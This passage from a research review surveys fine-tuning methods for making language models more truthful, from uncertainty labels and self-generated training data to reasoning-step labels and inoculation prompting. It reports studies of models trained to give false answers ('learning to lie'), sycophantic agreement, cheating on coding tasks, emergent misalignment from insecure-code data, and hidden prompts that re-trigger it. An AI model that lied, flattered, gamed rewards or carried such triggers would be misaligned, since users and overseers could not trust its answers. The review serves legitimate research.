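| Llama 3.1 8B, lesser-known things | 73.8 → 88.9 | 18.8 → 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, biographies | 49.6 → 54.4 | 47.5 → 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, lesser-known things | 80.6 → 83.1 | 39.9 → 45.2 |

Truthfulness rose in all 32 comparisons across different amounts and mixtures of data. Informativeness fell in all 16 comparisons for Llama but rose in 11 of the 16 for Qwen.

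UNITref keeps the original response and adds an output label after it, a section that lists the response's uncertain claims. As expected with a label in that position, the answers were neither significantly more truthful nor significantly less informative than those of an ordinary fine-tuned model, so any benefit has to come from the list.

The models learned fairly well which claims have high uncertainty scores. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of uncertain claims they listed and the share of certain claims they left out, was 57 to 72 per cent, where chance is 50. They were worse at separating false claims from true ones, which is what matters to a reader, with a balanced accuracy of only 50 to 55 per cent. A model would score 55 if it listed 30 per cent of its false claims and 20 per cent of its true ones. Even when the actual uncertainty scores were used in place of the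 models' lists, with the best possible cut-off, the figure rarely exceeded 65. The label was therefore weak mainly because uncertainty does not predict falsehood well, and better training on the same label could not have fixed that.

### Training on the model's own text

A developer can let the model write its own training answers, assuming that it will mostly write what it knows. This avoids having to estimate the model's knowledge claim by claim. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) adopted this approach in *FLAME* after trying the opposite.

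Llama 2 7B wrote biographies from memory and again with the help of retrieved documents, which raised its FActScore from 39.1 to 55.4. Even so, fine-tuning the model on the retrieval-backed biographies gave a score of 35.7, compared with 37.9 for fine-tuning on the biographies written from memory. The gap was wider with DPO. Training the model to prefer retrieval-backed text to its own lowered the score to 23.5, with an average of 35 false facts per biography. Training it to prefer the more accurate of two texts written from memory gave a score of 41.6.

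In the full method, a larger model trains on its own answers to requests that call for facts and on human answers to all other requests. In supervised fine-tuning, this raised the model's score on biographies from 44.7 to 49.5. Correct facts per biography fell slightly, from 21.1 to 19.9, while false ones fell more, from 26.8 to 19.5.

The assumption that a model writes what it knows is doubtful, because models also make things up. Two later comparisons with smaller models found no benefit from the FLAME recipe over ordinary fine-tuning. In biographies, Becker and colleagues found that 34.0 per cent of claims were supported with FLAME and 36.0 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues found 30.3 and 32.7 per cent.

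Filtering the model's text helps. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* compares filters while keeping the number of claims per training example roughly constant. These are its results for biographies written by Mistral 7B.

| Training text | Claims kept | Correct claims | Claims per answer | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | Treated as all correct | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
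| Wikipedia | Those the probe accepted | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Model's own | Random selection | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model's own | Those Wikipedia supported | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model's own | Those the probe accepted | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

The Wikipedia text was the most accurate training data, followed by the text checked against Wikipedia and then the probe-filtered text. The models trained on them ranked in the reverse order, with the probe-filtered text producing the most accurate model. The probe-filtered text also gave the best results for the two other models and the two other subjects (film and book plots, and medical terms), although in one case it led by only 0.1 points.

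About half of the gain comes from writing less, since random selection raised accuracy by 24 points without any attempt to pick out true claims. The probe added another 23 points. The best model was much more reliable than the original but gave much less information. Multiplying the averages in the table suggests that it gave about 8 correct claims and 2 or 3 false ones per biography, while the original gave about 19 correct and 44 false.

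### Learning the facts before the skill

Liu and colleagues take a different approach, called Prereq-Tune. Their method makes the facts known before the model has to use them, so there is nothing to filter out. It uses two sets of added LoRA weights, one for knowledge (K) and one for skill (S), on top of the original weights θ:

`Stage 1: choose K to minimise L(θ + K) on the facts`

`Stage 2: choose S to minimise L(θ + K + S) on the task, with K fixed`

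In the first stage, the model learns John Estes's birth date from many paraphrased statements and stores it in added weights, K. In the second, it learns to write biographies. Because K already supplies the date, a second set of added weights, S, can learn the form of a biography without learning to invent dates. Liu and colleagues then remove K and use the original weights plus S (θ + S). Sutradhar and Roger's tag worked similarly, but with the fact in the prompt instead of in added weights.

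The method can also use fictitious people. Liu and colleagues gave each invented person several versions of K with different facts, and trained a single S to write the biography that matched the installed version. In a test on new invented people with two conflicting sets of facts, the model's answers matched the installed version about 95 per cent of the time and the other version 7 to 13 per cent.

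More surprisingly, this carried over to real people once K was removed. With Llama 3 8B, accuracy on biographies was 45.3 per cent, compared with 32.7 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning on real biographies and 15.4 per cent for fine-tuning on the fictitious biographies without the first stage. The more accurate biographies contained fewer claims (16.0 instead of 20.8), but multiplying the number of claims by accuracy gives a slightly higher average number of correct ones (7.2 against 6.8). On medical topics, accuracy rose from 69.9 to 74.4 per cent with almost no change in length. So the model had become better at keeping to what it had learned, not just more reticent.

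### Questions about things that do not exist

The methods so far need a new estimate for every model. *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models* (Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel, 2026) avoids this by using terms that no model should know. Its dataset, HypoTermInstruct, pairs invented terms such as "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology" with real ones. The training answer explains the real term and states that the invented one is unknown.

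The study included 800 fine-tuning runs in 400 pairs. Both runs in a pair used the same settings and number of examples, but in one, HypoTermInstruct replaced about 13 per cent of the general instruction data. The table gives the median change in score, in points.

| Model | Invented-term test | FActScore | MMLU | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 | −1.87 |
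| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26 | −0.58 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35 | −2.29 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 | −0.46 |

The paired design makes it fairly certain that the data caused these changes, but it is less clear what they mean. Gemma gained about 25 points on the test of invented terms, which used different terms and topics from the training data but was produced by the same procedure. It gained less than one point on biographies of real people. A model can do well on invented terms by noticing that a name sounds made up, which doesn't help with a real but obscure person. *PhantomBench* (2026) also describes it as unclear whether a model's behaviour on invented concepts predicts its behaviour on rare real ones.

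The training did not make the models evasive about real terms. Explicit refusals to explain them rose by 0.1 to 1.8 points, but answers that ignored the terms fell by more. The drop in safety scores was significant only for the base models, which had no earlier safety training.

### Knowing more and declining more

Most fine-tuning for honesty uses real questions. As *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes it, developers ask a model questions, check its answers, and train it to decline the questions it got wrong. The trained model can still make things up, or it can decline too much.

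Gekhman and colleagues tried this with the mixture in which half the examples were Unknown, replacing the answers to those examples with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model attempted rose from 43.0 to 61.8 per cent. The table shows these results as outcomes per hundred questions, along with two models from *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of whether a model can correctly describe people, places and other things. The two tests differ, so rows are comparable only within each pair.

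| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, original answers | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0.0 | 43.0% |
| PaLM 2, with "I don't know" | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 | 61.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8 | 58.7 | 2.5 | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8 | 30.0 | 31.2 | 56.4% |

The number of correct answers went down in the first pair and is the same for both models in the second, whereas a model that knew more would give more correct answers. All the gain in accuracy comes from the third column.

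The change can still be worthwhile. The relabelled PaLM 2 gave about 7 fewer correct answers and 35 fewer wrong ones, so it is the better model if a wrong answer does more than a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good. Long training also damaged it less. After 50 passes, its accuracy on the questions it answered was still 61.8 per cent, although it declined a few more questions. But even careful training can leave a model declining many questions it could answer. When Liu and colleagues trained a model in the usual way to say "I don't know", it declined 35.5 per cent of the questions it knew the answer to, and an extended version of Prereq-Tune reduced this only to 33.6 per cent.

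Some scoring rules hide this drawback. Becker and colleagues compared several methods on one small model, Qwen 3 4B, by asking it for biographies of 500 people. Their version of FActScore treats a refusal as a perfect answer. Their own method, Recall Rewrite, removes claims that the model could not recall under questioning, and it raised that score from 34.1 to 76.4. The counts below are more informative. The numbers of unsupported claims are calculated from the other figures.

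| Training | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
| FLAME recipe | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 |
| UNITcut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 |

Recall Rewrite made the model far more reliable, but the model refused half the requests and made half as many supported claims. UNITcut scored lower, but its result is arguably more interesting. The model made as many supported claims as before and about a third fewer unsupported ones, and it did not refuse more often. It had become better at leaving out unsupported claims without learning more about these people.

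Becker and colleagues also varied the share of known claims in the training answers while keeping 302 refusals in every version. With only known claims, the model refused 214 of the 500 biographies, compared with 13 when half the claims were known and 4 when none were. A likely reason is that a model learns from refusals where its knowledge ends only if the other training answers stay within what it knows. If those answers state facts it does not know, adding "I don't know" to some of the data may achieve very little.

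## Labels on the steps of reasoning

A model that has learned a fact can still fail to state it. Many recent models write out long reasoning, usually called thinking, before they answer. Developers can label each part of this reasoning by its role, such as recalling a fact, checking it or drawing a conclusion. A model can solve a logic puzzle by reasoning from the premises in the question, but it cannot work out which country governs Christmas Island that way. If step labels make a model more accurate on factual questions like this, they must help it recall what it has learned or keep it from abandoning a right answer while it reasons.

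### What thinking does for a single fact

Thinking helps models recall facts, partly because each extra token gives them more computation, even when the tokens carry no information. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with thinking switched on and off. With thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 20.6 per cent of SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions. The researchers then replaced its thinking with the words "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and the score rose to 26.2 per cent. On a second set of questions, it rose from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent. Using the words only once helped less, so the length mattered. With its real thinking, the model scored only a little higher on a single attempt (27.9 and 56.9 per cent).

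The content of the thinking matters too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had recalled while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with thinking switched off. These facts helped more than filler of similar length. For instance, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, but it could when given its own list of the other kings. Thinking helps most with facts that the model struggles to recall directly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that thinking improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts it had stored by 20.1 points, compared with 11.3 for popular ones.

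Recalled facts can also be false. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4 per cent of answers were correct when every checkable fact in the thinking was true, and 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question. They did not insert false facts, so the comparison can't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers.

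Thinking sometimes makes a model wrongly answer a question it would otherwise have got right. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on trivia questions from TriviaQA. With thinking, the model's answers changed from wrong to right on 11.7 per cent of the questions and from right to wrong on 7.5 per cent. Models sample their answers at random, so some of these changes would also occur between two runs in the same mode. Even so, thinking made many right answers wrong despite the net gain of 4.2 points, and better training might prevent this.

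### How MR-Align uses step labels

*MR-Align* tries to prevent it by identifying which patterns of reasoning occur when thinking corrects an answer and which occur when it makes one wrong. The researchers had Qwen3-8B answer each question from NQ-Open (questions people typed into a search engine) and SciQ (school science) three times with thinking and three times without. They kept questions where thinking consistently made a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. After removing duplicates and reasoning of unsuitable length, they had 4,830 examples where thinking helped and 2,143 where it did harm.

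They then split each passage of thinking into segments. Two language models gave each segment one or two of the 15 role labels, and a third model settled cases where the first two disagreed too much. The labels are fairly subjective. When two people labelled 775 segments, they chose exactly the same labels for 51 per cent of them, though for 83 per cent one person's labels included all of the other's.

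The method uses the labels to study transitions, such as the move from retrieval to synthesis. It estimates how often each role follows each other role in the helpful examples, in the harmful ones and in all of them together. A segment with role b that follows one with role a then gets the weight

`w = Pr(b after a, in this group) / Pr(b after a, in all examples)`

limited to between 0.37 and 2.72. Suppose that after backtracking, the model backtracks again 10 per cent of the time overall but 20 per cent of the time in harmful reasoning. In a harmful example, the second backtracking segment gets a weight of 2.

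Training itself uses Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which works with single responses marked good or bad, whereas DPO needs pairs. KTO makes good responses more probable than they were under the original model and bad ones less probable. *MR-Align* changes only how much each segment counts:

`r = Σ w_t log [p_new(y_t) / p_old(y_t)] + log [p_new(answer) / p_old(answer)]`

Here y_t are the thinking tokens, and each probability depends on the text before it. Training raises r for helpful examples and lowers it for harmful ones, so it discourages the repeated backtracking about twice as strongly as it does a segment with a weight of 1.

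The labels affect the model only through the weights in the training objective. The model never reads them as input labels or learns to write them as output labels. The training text contains no headings such as "Retrieval" or "Synthesis", unlike the labelled Everest example.

### What the step labels added

The baseline is ordinary KTO on the same examples without labels. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. LongFact scores long answers by combining the share of claims that a search supports with the number of supported claims.

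| Test | Original, no thinking | Original, thinking | KTO without step labels | *MR-Align* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 22.7 | 34.1 | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| SciQ | 55.6 | 67.1 | 69.3 | 70.7 |
| SimpleQA | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| TruthfulQA (truthful answers) | 62.6 | 80.9 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| LongFact | 80.9 | 81.1 | 80.7 | 83.3 |

The labels added between 0.4 and 2.6 points. But on LongFact, plain supervised fine-tuning scored even higher, at 85.0, with 13 claims per answer instead of 19.

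The accuracy figures in the first three rows count a question as correct only if the right answer appears both in the thinking and as the final answer. A separate score gives the share of questions where it appears in just one of the two places. Together, the two scores give the share of questions where the right answer appeared at all. After training, this total rose from 44.0 to 44.5 per cent on NQ-Open and fell from 9.8 to 9.6 per cent on SimpleQA. So the model came up with the right answer about as often as before, but more often gave it in both places. Accuracy improved most on questions where the original model's thinking and answer had disagreed, and barely changed where both had been wrong.

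That is a real improvement in truthfulness, but the method can't supply knowledge the model lacks. Giving the original model search results raised its SimpleQA score from 4.5 to 66.4, and *MR-Align* then added 0.7 points.

The gains also vary with the model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B improved from 2.9 to 12.8 per cent on NQ-Open, but it may partly have learned to phrase its answers in the expected form, because it follows instructions poorly and the scoring compares words rather than meaning. Qwen3-4B became slightly less truthful on TruthfulQA (69.5 to 68.8). Qwen3-14B ended slightly below its original accuracy on all three short-answer tests, although ordinary KTO lowered it more. The method may do little for a model that already reasons well.

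In the ablations with Qwen3-8B, allowing only one label per segment lowered accuracy on NQ-Open from 37.3 to 35.3. Replacing the statistical method for handling double labels with simple counts lowered it to 35.8 but raised SimpleQA from 5.1 to 5.4. The method is also sensitive to the weight on harmful examples. A weight of 1.5 gave the scores in the table, but at 2.0 accuracy on NQ-Open fell to 31.7, below the original model. The researchers picked 1.5, the best of six values on all three short-answer tests, and also used it for the KTO run. Some of the advantage over KTO could therefore come from tuning. No published ablation shuffled the role labels, so uneven weights alone might work equally well.

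Wang and colleagues got gains of similar size without step labels. For each training question, their method generates six answers with thinking and two without, and scores each answer against the average of all eight. If thinking makes an answer worse than the direct ones, that answer therefore scores badly even when the other answers with thinking are no better. Across six sets of factual questions, Qwen3-8B's average rose from 27.6 to 29.6 per cent, compared with 27.9 for the same training with thinking in every answer. With a 4-billion-parameter model, training on random questions gave almost no gain, while training on questions where thinking made a clear difference raised the average from 22.8 to 25.5 per cent. *MR-Align* selects its questions in much the same way, and that selection may matter as much as the step labels.

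### Rewarding the facts a question needs

Role labels show that a step recalls something, but not whether it recalls the right thing. In *Metacognition as Reward*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead start from the knowledge each question requires. They used GPT-5.1 to extract this knowledge as a list of separate units for each of about 32,000 medical and scientific questions. GPT-5.1 also wrote a suitable solving process for each question, but they did not use it in training.

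The model in training sees only the question and a format to follow. It lists the knowledge it thinks relevant, writes a plan, may look back for something it missed, and answers. A larger model then compares the response with the hidden list and computes the reward:

`R = (k + r)/n + a(1 − 0.3s) + c`

Here n is the number of required units, k is how many the model listed at first, and r is how many it recovered by looking back. The score a, between 0 and 1, measures how well the answer follows the model's own plan. The value of s is 1 if the model skipped its plan and 0 otherwise, and c is 1 for a correct answer. The extracted knowledge is metadata about the question, but the model never reads it. This metadata affects training only through the first term of the reward.

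One training question shows how this can expose a missing fact. It describes a one-year-old with short stature, lethargy, constipation and a goitre (a swollen thyroid gland). Blood tests show too little thyroid hormone and too much of the hormone that stimulates the gland. The reference answer is an inborn defect in making thyroid hormone. Two of the five required units cover the blood tests and the symptoms. The other three are that a goitre means the gland is present, that defects in hormone production typically cause a goitre, and that a missing or misplaced gland usually doesn't.

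Suppose a model lists only the first two units, plans to match the findings to a cause, and concludes that the gland is missing. Its reward is 2/5 + 1 + 0 = 1.4. The plan was sensible and the model followed it, but its list doesn't include what a goitre implies. If the model looks back and recalls the other three units, it can rule out a missing gland, and a correct answer then earns the full reward of 3.

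The reward counts required facts but deducts nothing for false ones. For example, in a published sample of its training output, the model correctly answers that diethyl ether does not react with sodium, but while looking back it describes the splitting of ethers as "Williamson-type", although the Williamson reaction makes ethers. A wrong answer can also earn 2 points if it comes with a complete list and a plan that the model followed faithfully.

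Training raised the average score of Qwen3.5-9B over ten science and medical benchmarks from 64.6 to 67.6. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers alone raised it to 65.0. The largest gains came on tests that demand problem-solving, with 7.7 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 8 to 9 points on recent rounds of AIME, a mathematics competition. The model gained 0.8 points on MedMCQA, a large set of multiple-choice medical questions that rely more on memorised facts. The full set of 22 benchmarks does not include SimpleQA or TruthfulQA.

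In the ablations, the knowledge list had a clearer effect on the medical benchmarks than on the science ones. Without the list's term in the reward, the model averaged 66.2 on the medical benchmarks, barely above its 66.0 before training, compared with 67.7 with the full reward. On the science benchmarks it kept more than half of its gain (66.0, compared with 63.8 before training and 67.6 with the full reward). The differences are small, but they suggest that the list contributes something beyond the format.

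### When every step is in order

Wang and colleagues give a simple example of the opposite problem. Asked which country administers Christmas Island, a model without thinking correctly answered Australia. With thinking, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Here is a tidied version of that mistake with role labels:

- Retrieval: Christmas Island is a British overseas territory.
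- Causal reasoning: the United Kingdom administers its overseas territories.
- Self-verification: the answer is a country, as the question requires.
- Synthesis: the United Kingdom.

Each step fits its label and the conclusion follows from the premise, but the premise is false. If the first step called the island an Australian territory and the rest changed to match, the labels and the transitions between them would be the same. In training, the British version is placed among the harmful examples because the correct answer is known, but on a new question the role labels don't indicate such an error.

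A label would have to grade the content of the step to catch this. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) describes a method that uses a language model to compare each sentence of the reasoning with evidence such as Wikipedia text. A sentence scores 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The false premise about Christmas Island would score −1. If an answer earns a reward but contains a contradicted sentence, training makes that sentence less likely and reinforces the rest. Li and Ng report fewer hallucinations and better mathematical reasoning in models with 7 and 8 billion weights. But the method needs evidence for every training question, a requirement that *MR-Align* was designed to avoid.

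### Training on false reasoning

*Unveiling Imitation Learning* (Cho, 2024), an older experiment, tested the effect of fine-tuning on data with many well-formed explanations of false answers. Cho collected about 20,000 questions and used ChatGPT to write two chains of reasoning for each, one leading to the correct answer and one to a wrong answer. Cho then fine-tuned the 13-billion-weight versions of LLaMA 1 and LLaMA 2 on mixtures with different shares of false chains. The table shows the average score over all the benchmarks and the score on MMLU, where random guessing would give about 25.

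| False chains | LLaMA 1, average | LLaMA 2, average | LLaMA 2, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54.7 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| 25% | 52.8 | 55.8 | 54.4 |
| 50% | 52.1 | 54.1 | 52.7 |
| 75% | 50.1 | 51.1 | 49.3 |
| 100% | 48.0 | 45.7 | 19.7 |

A good deal of false reasoning lowered the models' scores only a little. With half the chains false, LLaMA 2 lost 2.9 points on average and 4.8 on MMLU. In the last row, the model scored below 25 on MMLU, which is about what it would score if it had merely forgotten the answers. This suggests that it could still often identify the right option and had learned to choose another. Cho describes this as learning to lie. For example, the model answered that humans live on the Sun and gave two true facts as reasons, that the Sun is the largest object in the solar system and that it provides heat and light.

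Retraining the fully corrupted LLaMA 2 on correct chains restored most of what it had lost, but it stayed somewhat below a model trained only on correct chains. The recovery also suggests that much of the model's knowledge had survived. The experiment can't show how much harm the false reasoning did, because every false chain came with a false answer. Training on the false answers alone might have had much the same effect.

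### Does training to reason make models less factual?

A developer who adds labelled reasoning to fine-tuning data also trains the model to reason at length, and studies disagree about how that affects its factual accuracy. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 reasoning models with versions that do not reason. Whether the reasoning models were more or less accurate depended on how they were trained.

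| Training for reasoning | Pairs | SimpleQA accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 4 | Rose in all | Rose in all |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | Fell in two | Fell in all, by 5.6 to 29.9 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 5 | Fell in four | Fell in three |

The last row is the most relevant to fine-tuning with labelled steps. Four of the five models had learned to reproduce the reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and each scored lower on average across the two tests than before. But the recipes differ in much more than these stages, including the data and the starting model. One of the four successful pairs is a single model, Qwen3-32B, with thinking on and off, so it tests the effect of thinking, not training.

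Li and Ng, however, found that models trained to reason hallucinated much more on three other tests, including TruthfulQA. Both they and Yao and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Yao and colleagues found R1 more accurate, by 4.7 points on SimpleQA and 2.2 on TriviaQA. Li and Ng examined 200 questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and traced most of R1's errors to incorrect reasoning steps. The results are compatible because the tests measure different skills, such as recalling an obscure date, avoiding a popular misconception or, in one of Li and Ng's tests, choosing the true answer from two candidates.

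Some of the disagreement comes from how often a model attempts an answer. Yao and colleagues measured accuracy, which scores "I don't know" the same as a false answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) counts the two separately. Of the SimpleQA questions that Grok-3 mini stopped answering falsely when it thought for longer, it declined to answer 93 per cent. When gpt-oss-20b thought for longer, it gave new false answers, 95 per cent of them to questions it had previously declined. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, also describes reinforcement learning as making models less willing to abstain, even on questions that have no answer.

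In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 58 sources for a study showing that one specific change, with everything else held fixed, made a model better at reasoning but less factual. They found none, but few studies were designed to test this. The question is still open, so neither "reasoning makes models hallucinate" nor its opposite is a safe general rule.

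### Whether the written reasoning explains the answer

Step labels describe the written reasoning, which is the cause of an answer only if the model relied on it. Yu and colleagues call this reliance process faithfulness. Even convincing reasoning doesn't establish it, so testing for it requires changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

Experiments by Gekhman and colleagues provide evidence that written reasoning sometimes contributes to an answer through its content and sometimes only by giving the model more computation. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash in what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, it answered wrongly without thinking but correctly with it, even though its thinking only restated the question and planned a search that it could not carry out. Repeated filler of about the same length also led to the right answer, while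 a single "Let me think." did not. Labels such as "planning" would have described this text accurately but would not have explained how the model got the year. On the question about the Nepalese kings, the facts in the reasoning did help, because filler of the same length led to a wrong answer.

There is also more direct evidence that a model's answer can fail to follow from its reasoning. Yao and colleagues describe models that reach one conclusion in their reasoning but give a different answer. They associate this fault mainly with reinforcement learning that skips the supervised stage. Yu and colleagues discuss tests in which a model accepted a correction to one of its steps but did not always change its final answer.

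The methods in this section address only part of the problem. *MR-Align* makes the thinking and the final answer agree more often. Chen and colleagues reward answers that follow the model's stated plan, but their grader judges this from the text. A model could earn that reward by writing a plan that suits an answer it would have given anyway. Deleting or altering a fact the model listed, then asking for the answer again, would better test whether the model used that fact.

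## Labels that state the purpose of a task

While a role label describes one step of an answer, a purpose label describes what the whole answer is for, like the statement of purpose in the Everest example. Adding a purpose label leaves the answer unchanged, so any gain in truthfulness has to come from the model learning something different from the same text.

### How a reason can change what a model learns

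Suppose a school worksheet gives "100 °C" as the boiling point of water on Everest because pupils have to find the mistake. A model trained on only the question and answer learns to give a wrong figure. If the example starts with "Purpose: show pupils a common mistake", the wrong figure fits the prompt, and the model can learn to predict it there without getting worse at ordinary questions.

The size of the effect follows from the loss. Treat the training answer as one of two options, with s for the model's score for that answer relative to the other and p for the resulting probability. The loss, −log p, then changes with the score at the rate

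`dL/ds = −(1 − p)`

Suppose the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 1 per cent without the label and 90 per cent with it. Training pushes that answer's score up with a strength of 0.99 without the label, but only 0.10 with it. The model can also associate what it learns with the label, which appears in every such example.

A purpose label can instead state which knowledge the answer should use, as in "Use only the passage below". This instruction doesn't excuse a mistake, and users would keep it in the prompt at test time, so it works if the model follows it. A label that gives the reason for a bad answer works if the bad behaviour disappears when the label is removed.

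### Requesting the unwanted trait

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned the first use into a method in *Inoculation Prompting*. They prefixed the training examples with an instruction requesting the trait they didn't want, fine-tuned as usual, and tested the model without the instruction.

The simplest experiment used correct solutions to school maths problems, rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. After fine-tuning on them, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also answered unrelated requests in Spanish and in capitals. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English but still often in capitals, although its training data contained no answers in capitalised English. With a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, adding the instruction to the training examples raised the share of answers in capitalised English from 2 to 75 per cent when the test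 prompt asked for concise answers, but only from 1 to 35 per cent when it didn't.

Tan and colleagues also applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. In the standard example, a model trained to write insecure code may go on to praise dictators or give dangerous medical advice. When the researchers put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples, the models rarely gave such answers once the prompt was removed. The method worked for three datasets, one of which contained only unusual tastes in art and music.

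The meaning of the label mattered here, unlike in MeCo, where random strings did as well as real web addresses. A prompt saying that the model's code often has a subtle error prevented most of the misalignment, but a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention the error did not. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first trained a model to speak Spanish whenever its prompt was "You are Bob." When used as a label, that sentence then reduced the model's use of Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did. This suggests that a label's effect can depend on what the model has learned to associate with it.

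The models still wrote insecure code without the prompt, perhaps because the prompt described malice in general and not insecure code.

### Two traits closer to truth

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes the same method, developed independently. One of its four experiments concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. The researchers trained a small model on conversations in which a user proposes a solution to a maths problem and the assistant praises and confirms it. The user was always right in this data, but the model learned to confirm wrong solutions as well. When the researchers added "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts, the model confirmed wrong solutions less often, on this task and on others, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the original maths task. Changing "Behave" to "Respond"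 removed much of the benefit.

In another experiment, every restaurant review in the training data that mentioned ambiance had a high rating, and the test data reversed this pattern. A training instruction that described the pattern recovered most of the accuracy the model lost by relying on this shortcut. Instructions that named food or shoe size instead did much worse. The model became more accurate at judging the tone of a review, not at recalling facts.

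Wichers and colleagues also tested the mechanism. If an instruction works by making the behaviour expected, then the instructions that most strongly produce the behaviour before training should give the best protection. The correlation between the two was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. The fifth case fits the theory less well, because an untuned base model never cheated on coding problems when told to, yet training with the same instructions still reduced cheating. The instructions may have raised the probability of cheating by too little to show up in samples, or there may be another explanation. In two of the four settings, preliminary experiments also suggested that the protection weakens with longer training.

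### Insecure code for a class

The study that discovered emergent misalignment included a control that tests a purpose label fairly directly. Both versions of the data contain the same insecure code, but in one the user asks for insecure code and gives a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. The study found no broad misalignment in models trained on that version. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes this control and repeats it with newer models.

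In one of the new comparisons, GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code written by Anthropic's Claude. When the prompts included no stated purpose, 57.7 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers to a standard set of open-ended questions were misaligned. Adding a purpose to the prompts, with no other change, reduced this to 0.2 per cent.

The users' messages both request insecure code and justify the request, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered. Tan and colleagues' "malicious, evil" prompt contains no good reason for the behaviour but has a similar effect. This suggests that making the behaviour expected is enough, whether or not its purpose is respectable.

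Tan and colleagues also found that models trained on the educational data wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without the stated purpose. The label kept the behaviour from spreading to other subjects but did not remove it. If facts work the same way, a model trained on labelled mistakes about boiling points might stay reliable about history but still get boiling points wrong.

### When the behaviour comes back

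Some misalignment also remained. When Dubiński and colleagues put the standard questions inside a message about preparing class materials, 8.0 per cent of the answers were misaligned, even though the message ruled out deliberate errors. In a larger set of runs the figure was 7.1 per cent, compared with almost none for models trained on secure code. The effect depends on the model and the data. GPT-4o hardly showed it (0.3 per cent), and it disappeared when GPT-4.1 had written the insecure code itself.

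Inoculation prompts can leave triggers that are harder to guess. After GPT-4.1 had trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt, even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought out misaligned answers, which it did not do in the original model. *Conditional misalignment* also describes models that respond to the opposite of their training instruction. Similarly, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that negating an instruction containing an invented token often still brought the behaviour back. Similarity between the model's hidden states may explain some of this. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the strongest triggers are prompts whose hidden states resemble those of the training prompt, and that this resemblance predicts a trigger's strength better than similarity between the texts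 does.

For one of these datasets, Dubiński and colleagues collected 6,000 trivia questions with confidently wrong answers, such as that Mars is the 47th planet from the Sun. They trained models on them with an instruction to answer trivia incorrectly. With the same instruction at test time, 21.6 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers to the open-ended questions were misaligned if another model had written the false training answers, and 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them. When the training responses also included reasoning about why a wrong answer was wanted, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 3.1 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent when that reasoning was removed. The test questions were not trivia, so these figures don't show whether the models went back to answering trivia correctly without the instruction.

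The method can still be useful. Dubiński and colleagues note that it cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in Anthropic's reinforcement learning experiments, and that the company has started using it to train Claude.

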